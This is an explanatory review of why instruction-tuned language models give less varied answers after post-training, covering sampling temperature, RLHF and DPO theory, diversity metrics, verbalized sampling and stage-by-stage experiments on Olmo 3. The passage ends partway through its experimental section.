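# Output diversity and consistent personas in instruction-tuned language models

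## How instruction-following models are made, and what variety and persona mean

A large language model is a computer program that estimates what comes next in a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models that have been trained further to answer requests, which researchers call instruction-tuned models. These models can draft contracts, write limericks and adopt a character's voice, such as a pirate's. If a user makes the same request for a limerick twenty times, though, the results are often much alike. Research on output diversity measures how alike they are. Research on personas examines whether the character that comes through in the answers stays the same from one answer to the next. People easily confuse the two, and knowing how the models work helps to distinguish them.

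### Predicting and sampling text

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has the score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

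Here $T$ is the *temperature*, which the model's operator sets. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy example of a customer-service program whose next token is one of four actions, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Only the temperature changes between the rows below.

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask for clarification | Deny request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
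| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

A second piece of software, the decoder, then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one, so this program would look up the order every time. A sampling decoder draws at random according to the probabilities, and at temperature 1 it would do something else about 36% of the time. The decoder adds the chosen token to the text, and the process repeats. Each prediction depends on the tokens already chosen, so one different draw near the start can lead two runs of the same prompt to produce very different text.

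Greedy decoding works badly for open-ended writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that searching for highly probable text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced bland passages that fell into loops. One news story about unicorns repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Sampling from the full distribution produced near-gibberish, because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together have substantial probability. Their remedy was *top-p* sampling, also known as nucleus sampling. The decoder keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and draws a token from the set. In the toy case at temperature 1, a top-p of 0.8 leaves only "look up order" and "escalate case", with rescaled probabilities of about 76% and 24%.

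Any measurement of a model's diversity therefore depends on the sampling settings used. Users can no longer change those settings on some current models. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests whenever the model reasons before it answers, and GPT-6 Astra has no mode without reasoning. Anthropic's servers reject any non-default value of these settings for Claude Opus 5. Users who want more varied answers from these models have to ask for them in the prompt.

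### From base model to assistant

Developers first train the network only to predict the next token in an enormous collection of books, web pages, code and forum threads. They adjust its internal parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The result is called a *base model*. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that such prediction demands a lot. In one of their example stories, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A sensible continuation has to take account of what each of them wants and knows.

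A base model continues any document it is given, including an instruction. After "Write a poem about rain", it might well produce the next exercise on a school worksheet. Prompting alone can partly fix this. If the prompt looks like a transcript of a person talking to a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is a helpful reply. Askell and colleagues (2021), cited by Marks and colleagues, put fourteen sample conversations before the user's request, and the model served as a rudimentary assistant without any change to its parameters.

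*Post-training* is everything developers do to the parameters after that point. It commonly starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). People or other models write example answers, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers. The calculation is the same as for the base model, but the text covers a much narrower range.

Good example answers are expensive to write, and it is often easier to judge which of two answers is better. *Preference training* exploits this. In its classic form, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices as a numerical score. The language model then generates answers, and training pushes it towards the ones that score well. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation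 and Diversity*, give the full reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$R(x,y) = RM(x,y) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_{RL}(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{SFT}(y|x)\big)$$

$RM$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_{SFT}$ is the model after SFT, and $\pi_{RL}$ is the model in training. The subtracted term is the *KL penalty*. The KL divergence $D_{KL}$ takes answers from $\pi_{RL}$ and averages the logarithm of how much more probable they are under $\pi_{RL}$ than under $\pi_{SFT}$. It is zero if the two models are the same. The weight $\beta$, which Kirk and colleagues set at 0.05, controls the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates what people like, and a language model trained to maximize its score without constraint can end up producing badly written answers that still score well.

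*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as the reference point. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) needs neither a reward model nor a rater, because a program checks the answer by running code against tests or comparing the final number with the known solution. "Helpfulness training" is a loose name for SFT and preference training together. It doesn't include RLVR, which rewards correctness, though current assistants usually get both kinds of training.

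Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers published a copy of the model after every stage. These copies let outsiders see at which stage a change in the answers appeared, which they cannot do with ChatGPT or Claude. For the version that reasons before answering, SFT used about 2.3 million worked examples, all from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO used about 200,000 pairs, and RLVR used about 105,000 prompts and no KL penalty. The developers also released versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

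### What "varied responses" can mean

People who call a model's responses varied may mean that it handles a wide range of tasks, such as writing a sonnet when asked for one or explaining tax when asked about it. Product demonstrations highlight this kind of variety, and it is the kind that users who bring a new problem every day will mostly notice.

A model can vary its wording without varying its ideas. Suppose a user asks twice for a weekend activity and gets "Take a walk in the woods" and then "How about a forest hike?" The answers share almost no words but make the same suggestion. A model with varied ideas would have suggested the walk the first time and, say, a pottery class the second. A model can also handle every task while having only one idea per request, so evidence about one kind of variety doesn't show whether a model has the others.

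Kirk and colleagues drew a further distinction, between answers to one prompt and answers to many. They took 500 prompts and sampled 16 answers to each at temperature 1. Write $O_i$ for the set of answers to prompt $i$, $O_i[1]$ for the first answer in that set, $N$ for the number of prompts, and $D$ for any measure that turns a set of texts into a diversity score. Then

$$\text{Per-prompt diversity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i)$$

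$$\text{Across-prompt diversity} = D\left(\bigcup_{i=1}^{N} O_i[1]\right)$$

Per-prompt diversity scores each prompt's answers separately and averages the scores. Across-prompt diversity takes one answer from each prompt and scores the resulting pile. (Kirk and colleagues' own terms are "per-input" and "cross-input".)

An invented example shows how the two differ. Three models each write three stories about a sailor, three about a baker and three about a queen. A reader notes the plot of each story and scores a set of stories by the share of pairs whose plots differ.

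| | Sailor | Baker | Queen | Per-prompt | Across-prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | shipwreck, shipwreck, shipwreck | contest, contest, contest | betrayal, betrayal, betrayal | 0 | 1 |
| Model B | shipwreck, mutiny, treasure | contest, fire, romance | betrayal, exile, war | 1 | 1 |
| Model C | homecoming, homecoming, homecoming | homecoming, homecoming, homecoming | homecoming, homecoming, homecoming | 0 | 0 |

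A person who asks for each story once cannot tell Model A from Model B. The difference appears only when someone repeats a request, or when many people send the same one and compare the stories. Model C has the more serious fault, since its plot does not depend on the request. Real models fall between these extremes, and across-prompt scores are usually higher than per-prompt scores because different questions call for different answers.

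### Scoring a set of answers

No reader can compare plots in thousands of stories, so researchers use automatic measures for $D$. Four of them recur in the literature.

*Distinct n-grams* measures wording. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens, and the measure counts how many different ones a set of answers contains, usually for each $n$ from 1 to 5. Because the raw count depends on length, researchers use an adjusted version. With $U$ different n-grams among $C$ in total, and a vocabulary of size $V$,

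$$\text{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right)}$$

where the denominator is the number of different items that $C$ random draws from the vocabulary would produce on average.

*Embedding similarity* aims at meaning. A separate network converts each answer into a list of numbers, its embedding, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For $K$ answers with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_K$, the diversity score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

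$$D = 1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

The two suggestions to go walking would score as varied on n-grams and as nearly identical here.

*Entailment-based diversity* measures how much the answers differ in what they claim. A classifier estimates whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In Karouzos and colleagues' version, a score near 0 means the answers imply one another, a score near 1 means they are logically independent, and a score above 1 means they contradict one another on balance. The measure is useful for questions of opinion, where opposing answers such as "yes, because it is fair" and "no, because it is unfair" may have very similar embeddings.

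The *Vendi score* expresses diversity as an effective number of different answers. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed the idea from ecology, where a forest with ten species of which one makes up nearly all the trees counts as having little more than one. They put the similarity of every pair of answers into a table with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, divide it by $n$, compute its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ (numbers that describe how the answers group together) and take

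$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right)$$

The Vendi score runs from 1, when all answers are identical, to $n$, when no two have anything in common. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a taxonomy of such measures, gives the same two endpoints. Sixteen stories split evenly among four unrelated plots score exactly 4. If thirteen share one plot and the other three have a plot each, the score is about 2.0, even though there are still four plots. Average similarity is harder to read as a count. When the number of equal groups goes from two to four to eight, the Vendi score doubles each time, while the average-based score rises from roughly 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.88.

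None of the four measures accounts for quality. Gibberish counts as very diverse, and so do sixteen different wrong answers to a sum, so Friedman and Dieng advise pairing their score with a measure of quality. Length also causes problems, and Kirk and colleagues focused their diversity analysis on short summaries partly because they suspected that the measures work poorly on long answers. Scores from different studies are also not directly comparable. For example, Karouzos and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, which by itself would usually make answers look more alike than sampling at temperature 1. Their Vendi score uses the same embeddings as their similarity score, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

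### Personas, and why consistency is not repetition

A *persona* is a stable combination of traits, values and manner expressed in a model's answers. Marks and colleagues use the word for any character that a model learns to simulate from its training text, including the assistant. The *default Assistant* is the persona that a post-trained model shows unless asked for another. An *assigned persona* is a role given in a prompt, such as a gruff ship's doctor in 1805.

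To be consistent, the doctor has to stay gruff, know nothing of penicillin, and hold the same low opinion of the captain in his fiftieth answer as in his first. He can still talk about almost anything. He could tell a hundred different jokes, about leeches or rum or the captain's handwriting, and a listener would recognise him in every one. A model might also do the opposite and tell one joke about leeches a hundred times, sometimes in the voice of the gruff doctor and sometimes in that of a cheerful modern physician.

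Per-prompt diversity therefore doesn't show whether a model has a steady character. A steady character can lower diversity somewhat, since a person who is always gruff will reuse certain words and attitudes. But a test of consistency has to measure the traits themselves, across many prompts and over long conversations. Stock phrases are poor evidence of consistency. For example, OpenAI's warning to developers that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions" is about repetition, not about whether the model's values or temperament hold steady.

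Many people credit helpfulness training with the variety they see in assistants. A fair test of that belief compares a base model with its post-trained successor on the same requests and at the same sampling settings, and measures variety in tasks, wording and ideas separately. The base model also needs a prompt that gets it to produce an answer, because otherwise its rambling will look like variety. The test should distinguish whether helpfulness training creates variety that the base model lacked, reveals variety that was already there but hard to reach with a plain request, or reduces it.

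## Theory: why training on ratings narrows the answers

For the standard objective in preference training, algebra gives the exact mix of answers that would score best. At commonly used settings, that mix is much narrower than the one the model started with. Real training runs usually stop before they reach it, so the algebra shows that training pushes the model towards less varied answers, but only experiments can measure how much variety a particular model loses.

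### The mix of answers that scores best

Take a single prompt. Let $\pi_{ref}(y)$ be the probability that the starting model, usually the product of SFT, gives the answer $y$. Let $r(y)$ be the reward for that answer before any penalty. Training searches for new probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximize the average reward minus the KL penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}$$

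Both sums weight each answer by $\pi(y)$, so they combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The terms in the lower part of the fraction do not add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, $Z$, turns them into proper probabilities:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective is then $J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Training cannot change $Z$, and the KL divergence is lowest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best model therefore gives each answer its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled to sum to 1. DPO has the same optimum because its formula is derived from this one.

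A small β here means a weak penalty. Some papers use β for the inverse quantity, so readers have to invert those values before comparing them with the ones below.

Suppose the starting model gives three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and β is 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used.

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
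| Equal rewards | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Third answer earns 0.1 more | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| Third answer earns 0.2 more | 4% | 3% | 93% |

These reward gaps are small. Developers commonly fit a reward model so that a score difference of $d$ means raters choose the better answer a fraction $1/(1+e^{-d})$ of the time. On that scale, a gap of 0.1 stands for raters who split 52.5% to 47.5%, and a gap of 0.2 for a split of 55% to 45%. Raters who barely care which answer they get can thus produce a model that gives one of them nine times in ten. (Developers often rescale rewards before training, which has the same effect as changing β.)

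### Weak penalties and equal rewards

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) concludes from this formula that diversity collapse is often the correct solution to the problem developers set. In those cases, more computing power or better optimization would only bring the model closer to collapse.

Their first case is a weak penalty. With β at 0.001, which they describe as a common choice, a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward one by $e^{100}$, a 44-digit number. They checked this in a small simulation with 100 possible outputs. The trained distribution concentrated on the highest-reward output at low β, while a high β covered the good outputs better but also left more probability on poor ones.

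The second case is RLVR, where correct answers usually get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0. Equal rewards cancel in the ratio of two correct answers' probabilities, so that ratio stays the same as in the starting model, whatever the value of β. If the starting model finds one valid proof 15 times as often as another, a perfectly trained model does too, although both proofs become more common as wrong answers disappear.

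Under the same formula, the optimum leaves every answer with some probability, since an exponential is never zero. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) point this out and discuss it as a protection against collapse in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, where they use KL and entropy terms to train a network that checks steps of mathematical reasoning. The algebra is right in both papers, but it matters more to a user whether an answer ever turns up than whether it has any probability. In the last row of the table, all three answers have some probability, yet about a third of the time sixteen samples would all be the third answer. With β at 0.001 and a gap of 0.1, nobody would in practice see the other two.

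Other researchers blame the direction of the KL term. The penalty above averages over the trained model's answers, which makes it a *reverse* KL. A *forward* KL averages over the starting model's answers. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes reverse KL as mode-seeking, meaning it favours a few likely answers, and argues that researchers have neglected the alternatives for RLVR. GX-Chen and colleagues think the term "mode-seeking" is misleading for language models, because it comes from problems in which a simple curve has to approximate a complicated one. A single bell curve fitted to two humps must settle on one or straddle both, depending on the direction of the KL, but a language model is flexible enough to fit both humps.

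They also derive the optimum for a forward KL penalty, $\beta\,\pi_{ref}(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$, with $\Lambda$ set so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the example above, with β at 0.05, the third answer's probability is about 65% for a gap of 0.1 and 81% for a gap of 0.2. With β at 0.001 and a gap of 0.1, it is 99%. Forward KL concentrates the answers less than reverse KL when the gap is large, but both concentrate them when the penalty is weak.

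On this account, a larger β should preserve more variety but lower the reward somewhat. The next section covers an experiment in which Kirk and colleagues tested this prediction.

### Changing the reward so that good answers tie

Under this formula, a rare answer becomes as likely as a common one if its reward is higher by β times the logarithm of the ratio of their starting probabilities. In the example, the third answer would need a reward $0.05 \times \log(0.5/0.2)$, or about 0.046, higher than the first answer's.

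GX-Chen and colleagues turn this into a training method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In each batch, the algorithm finds all answers whose reward exceeds a threshold and picks the one most likely under the starting model as the anchor. It then gives each of the others the anchor's reward plus the bonus needed to make it as likely as the anchor under the optimal policy. Answers below the threshold keep their original reward.

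In the first test, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded either number equally if it was correctly formatted. With ordinary KL penalties of several strengths, all but one run ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1. With MARA, many runs produced both about equally often.

A second test used open-ended requests and a reward model. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B gave an average of 4.01 functionally different answers per prompt. It gave 3.96 after training with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and 4.14 and 4.62 with the two versions of MARA, with standard errors of about 0.25. MARA also led to higher rewards from a second reward model that was not used in training. However, the diversity score based on embeddings fell under every method, from 0.220 to between 0.186 and 0.193. In drug design, MARA found between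 4% and 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the usual algorithm, but the error margins overlapped in most comparisons. MARA clearly fixes the problem in the toy case, but the evidence that it makes prose more varied is weak.

The theory also doesn't fully explain the results of the 1-or-2 test. When both numbers earn equal rewards, the optimal model keeps the starting model's proportions, so a model that began with some of each number should have ended with some of each. In the ordinary runs, the answers narrowed more than this predicts.

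### How training favours answers that are already common

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the path that training takes as well as its end point. They study the plain average reward, $J = \sum_i p_i r_i$, with no KL penalty. Write $z_i$ for an answer's raw score and $p_i$ for its softmax probability. If training moves the scores steadily uphill on $J$, each score changes at the rate

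$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the current average reward. The logarithm of the odds between two answers is just the difference between their scores, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r) - p_j\,(r_j - \bar r)$$

Training reinforces an answer in proportion to how likely the model already is to give it. If two answers are equally good, the more common one appears more often in the training samples, so it gets more reinforcement and becomes even more common.

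Under this objective, the probabilities of equally good answers drift apart only while worse answers hold the average reward down. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable even when rewards are equal, but their equation supports only the narrower claim. If all three answers in the example earn the same reward, none is above average, and their probabilities don't change. Suppose instead that the first two answers are correct and the third is wrong, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. By the time the wrong answer has dropped from 20% to 1%, the correct ones stand at about 78% and 21%. The optimum with a KL penalty would have kept them in their original ratio of five to three, at roughly 62% and 37%. The drift slows as the wrong answer becomes rare, but much of it has already happened by then.

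This may explain the 1-or-2 runs, in which the model also had to learn the answer format, so at first many of its answers received no reward. Those runs had a KL penalty, which counteracts the drift. The theorem applies most directly to training without one, such as the RLVR stage of Olmo 3.

The proposed remedy, *inverse probability scaling*, divides each reward by the probability of the outcome. This cancels the multiplier, so training settles with each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. If two answers both earn a reward of 1, each ends up with a probability of one half. If the rewards are 1 and 0.5, the probabilities are two thirds and one third, so the model still gives the mediocre answer a third of the time.

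Sinha and colleagues added the scaling to GRPO and tested it on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles whose valid solutions are all known. The figures are the share of those solutions that the trained model produced.

| Puzzle type | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D block structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

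Another experiment used a grid world with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO reached both early in training but then went to the one with 35 paths nearly every time, even with a bonus for randomness. The scaled version of GRPO kept reaching both. A story plot with many possible wordings is like a destination with many paths.

The gains on HypoSpace are far larger than MARA's on open-ended requests, but the puzzles suit the method, which estimates each outcome's probability by counting how often it appears in a small group of samples. Results varied widely with group size. On the causal puzzles, one setting recovered 43.9% with groups of 16 and 25.6% with groups of 32. Counting does not work for prose. Each of sixteen short stories is a different text, so the scaling would treat them all alike unless a second program first sorted them by plot.

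### Raters who prefer the familiar

The arguments so far take the rewards as given. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace differences in reward between equally good answers, such as jokes or stories, to the raters. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have met before and judge easily read text to be truer and better. Raters should therefore tend to choose the more conventional of two equally good answers, a tendency Zhang and colleagues call *typicality bias*.

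They measure how conventional an answer is by its probability under a base model, since a base model learns what text usually looks like. The reward then has two parts:

$$r(y) = r_{true}(y) + \alpha\log\pi_{ref}(y)$$

Here $r_{true}$ is the answer's real merit and α is the strength of the bias. (The full version also has a noise term, which cancels.) Substituting this into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{ref}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{true}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

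Any positive α raises the starting probabilities to a power above 1, which makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones less so. With β at 0.05 and α at 0.1, the power is 3, so three equally good answers that began at 50%, 30% and 20% end at about 78%, 17% and 5%. Applying a temperature of one third to the starting probabilities of whole answers would have the same effect, but training builds the change into the model, so a user cannot undo it by setting the temperature back to 1.

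To look for the bias in real data, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the answer that a base model found more probable also got the higher helpfulness rating. This happened more often than expected by chance. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation above average in typicality was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated more helpful than an answer one standard deviation below average. In a looser test on four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

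The answers behind these figures were matched on correctness but not on clarity, tone or completeness. Well-organized prose may be both more probable and more helpful, in which case part of α reflects real merit. The looser test has the same weakness, and in one of its datasets GPT-4 rather than a person rated the answers.

The second problem is that the researchers estimated α from the *average* log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If all answers have $L$ tokens, the power becomes $1 + \alpha/(\beta L)$. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.05, it is only about 1.1 for an answer of 100 tokens, but with β at 0.001 it would be 6.7. The bias looks real, but how strongly it narrows a long answer depends heavily on the penalty β.

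Better reward models would not remove raters' bias toward familiar answers, because that bias is part of the preferences the models learn. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfect estimate of raters' preferences can carry the bias over, and that more data of the same kind does not help.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose *verbalized sampling*, a remedy that needs no training. A collapsed model gives the most typical response to whatever prompt it receives. When asked for a joke about coffee, it gives one particular joke, but when asked for five, it lists five different ones. Verbalized sampling asks for five jokes together with the probability of each. In principle, the stated probabilities can reproduce the spread of the base model, which a plain list cannot do because it gives every item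 equal weight.

The trials covered about ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives averages across models. The first three rows use embedding-based diversity, where 100 is the maximum.

| | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
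| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Share of valid answers covered, questions such as "Name a US state" | 10% | 64% | 67% |
| Distance from a fair die (KL divergence, lower is better) | 0.926 | 0.058 | 0.027 |

The published summary reports that verbalized sampling makes creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting. That range is correct, but asking for a plain list already produces most of the gain, about two thirds of it for poems, three fifths for stories and nine tenths for jokes. A model writing a list can also avoid repeating jokes already in its context, which has little to do with probabilities. Human raters ranked the three methods in the same order. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of poems averaged 1.90 for direct prompting, 2.07 for lists and 2.39 for verbalized sampling.

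Asking a model to state a probability for each answer matters more when some answers should be more common than others. When asked to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "California" 95 times in 100. The researchers compared the probabilities stated by GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet with how often each state occurs in a large collection of web pages. The stated probabilities were much closer to the web frequencies than a plain list was, with KL divergences of about 0.14 and 0.15, against 0.44 for the list. The researchers describe this as a proof of concept on a toy question. In a simulation of people deciding how much to give to charity, asking for probabilities also brought the distribution of donations closer to the real one than asking for a plain list did, but a small model fine-tuned on the human conversations came closer still.

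Users can increase variety further by asking for answers with a probability below a threshold such as 0.01. The method takes more time and tokens, and longer lists lower the quality of each item. With five items, average quality scores fell by one to three points out of 100. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones and lost less quality. Factual accuracy stayed about the same, and the models still refused more than 97% of harmful requests.

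The developers of Tulu 3, an open model family, released a copy after each training stage, so it is possible to test whether variety survives post-training. In the 70-billion-parameter version, diversity under direct prompting fell from 22.5 in the base model to 5.3 after DPO. Verbalized sampling raised the DPO model's score to about 15, two thirds of the base model's level. The DPO model therefore retained much of the base model's variety, but direct prompting no longer brought it out.

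The remedy works because the model only has to *describe* a spread of answers, and a user or a program can then make the draw. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) concludes that the models cannot make the draw themselves. The corrections it tested included telling the model how often it had given an answer (for instance, "3" in 94.5% of 200 runs), showing it 20 examples with the right proportions, and walking it through a method for drawing at random.

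### Narrowing without any reward

SFT has no reward, so these arguments don't apply to it. It narrows answers by imitating examples. Let $q(y)$ be the share of example answers that are $y$. Training maximizes the average log-probability of the examples, $\sum_y q(y)\log\pi(y)$, which is largest when $\pi$ equals $q$. If 90% of the examples use the first of the three answers and 5% use each of the others, a perfectly trained model will move from 50%, 30% and 20% to 90%, 5% and 5%, even if nobody prefers the first answer.

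Most SFT datasets contain a single answer to each prompt, so a model that memorized them would give only one answer to each. Models generalize instead, and they learn features that the examples share, such as an opening phrase, a layout or a recurring name. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that one open model kept writing about a man called Elias and a lighthouse, which Hamilton and Mimno traced to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

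Imitation can also preserve or increase variety, since the model moves towards its examples whether or not they are varied. The same paper cites work by Liu in which SFT left diversity intact and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are more varied than the human text they should match, and that fine-tuning can correct both too much variety and too little. Training only on examples from one or two other models, as with Olmo 3's reasoning version, should produce less variety than training on examples from thousands of people.

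Reward theory therefore explains only part of the narrowing. It cannot explain the survey simulations, discussed later, in which a model collapsed without any RLHF. It also does not cover SFT or the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, which *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* lists as another cause of sameness. Fixing the reward may not be enough for fiction. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that the emotional arcs and openings of stories had narrowed even in models trained with methods designed to preserve diversity, and that the usual measures of wording and embedding similarity did not detect this.

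## Training experiments: what each stage adds and removes

Kirk and colleagues trace the idea of diversity collapse to 2022, when the pseudonymous writer janus suggested that RLHF biases a model towards one style of text, whatever the prompt. The effect became known as mode collapse, and people disagreed about its cause. The web essay *Generative AI mode collapse* calls it a side effect of learning from preferences and mentions models that refuse to write unrhymed poetry. A LessWrong post was titled *rlhf does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, but its author said in the comments that they had not meant that the reports of collapse were wrong. They had tried to settle the matter with OpenAI's embeddings, but gave up because these placed similar texts far apart.

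### RLHF against supervised fine-tuning

Kirk and colleagues ran the first careful test. They trained LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter base model, to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT on about 120,000 examples and then with RLHF, using a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. For general instructions, they used existing models from the AlpacaFarm project. GPT-4 judged the answers against reference answers. Some tests used material unlike the training data, with news articles instead of Reddit posts and multi-step instructions instead of single requests.

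RLHF beat SFT on every test set. In summarization, both models lost about as much quality when they moved from Reddit to news, so RLHF was no more robust than SFT. It was more robust on the multi-step instructions, where its quality dropped much less than SFT's. This robustness may be why RLHF models seem so much better in practice, since real users send many requests that no training set contains.

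However, RLHF made the summaries less varied. Sixteen RLHF summaries of the same post were far more alike in wording and meaning than sixteen SFT summaries, although the entailment-based measure showed no meaningful difference. Across-prompt diversity fell only slightly, meaning that RLHF summaries of different posts were a little more alike. Kirk and colleagues still count this small fall as evidence for janus's suggestion.

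They also tried using the reward model without training on it. In *best-of-16*, the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. Across-prompt diversity, in both wording and meaning, was at least as high as with plain SFT. The reward model's preferences alone therefore cannot explain the across-prompt loss, and something about the reinforcement learning must contribute.

RLHF and SFT models did not differ meaningfully in output diversity on general instructions. This is weak evidence that RLHF preserved diversity, because Kirk and colleagues had doubts about how well their measures work on long answers, and RLHF models tend to write longer answers.

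When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty by raising its coefficient β, both quality and per-prompt diversity fell. The formula for the reward optimum predicts that a stronger penalty preserves diversity. The result does not refute the formula, because real runs need not reach the optimum, but developers cannot rely on the penalty to preserve diversity.

These comparisons all started from the SFT model, so none of them compares an assistant with its base model. Later studies also examined the earlier stage, and they attributed the loss of diversity to different causes. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony et al., 2024) measured diversity after each step of a controlled pipeline. It found that SFT and reward-based training had different effects on the spread of the model's next-token predictions and on the variety of its finished outputs.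 *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang et al., 2025) attributed the loss in mathematical reasoning to SFT. As SFT made a model's single attempts more accurate, the model's chance of getting at least one right answer in many attempts fell quickly, and reinforcement learning did not restore it.

### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues suspected that the training data mattered as much as the method. They compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, made up of a 7-billion-parameter base model and the 12 models its developers trained from it along three training paths.

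- The Think line reasons at length before answering. It went through SFT, DPO and RLVR.
- The Instruct line answers directly and went through the same three stages with different data. Its SFT used about 2.2 million examples from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, where Think's came from two models.
- The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mix.

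Each model answered every prompt 16 times. The prompts came from 15 tasks, usually with 500 prompts per task, and the tasks included summarization, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values. For the Think models, the researchers deleted the reasoning and compared only the final answers.

The table gives the average change at each stage in embedding-based diversity, as a percentage of the base model's score.

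| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

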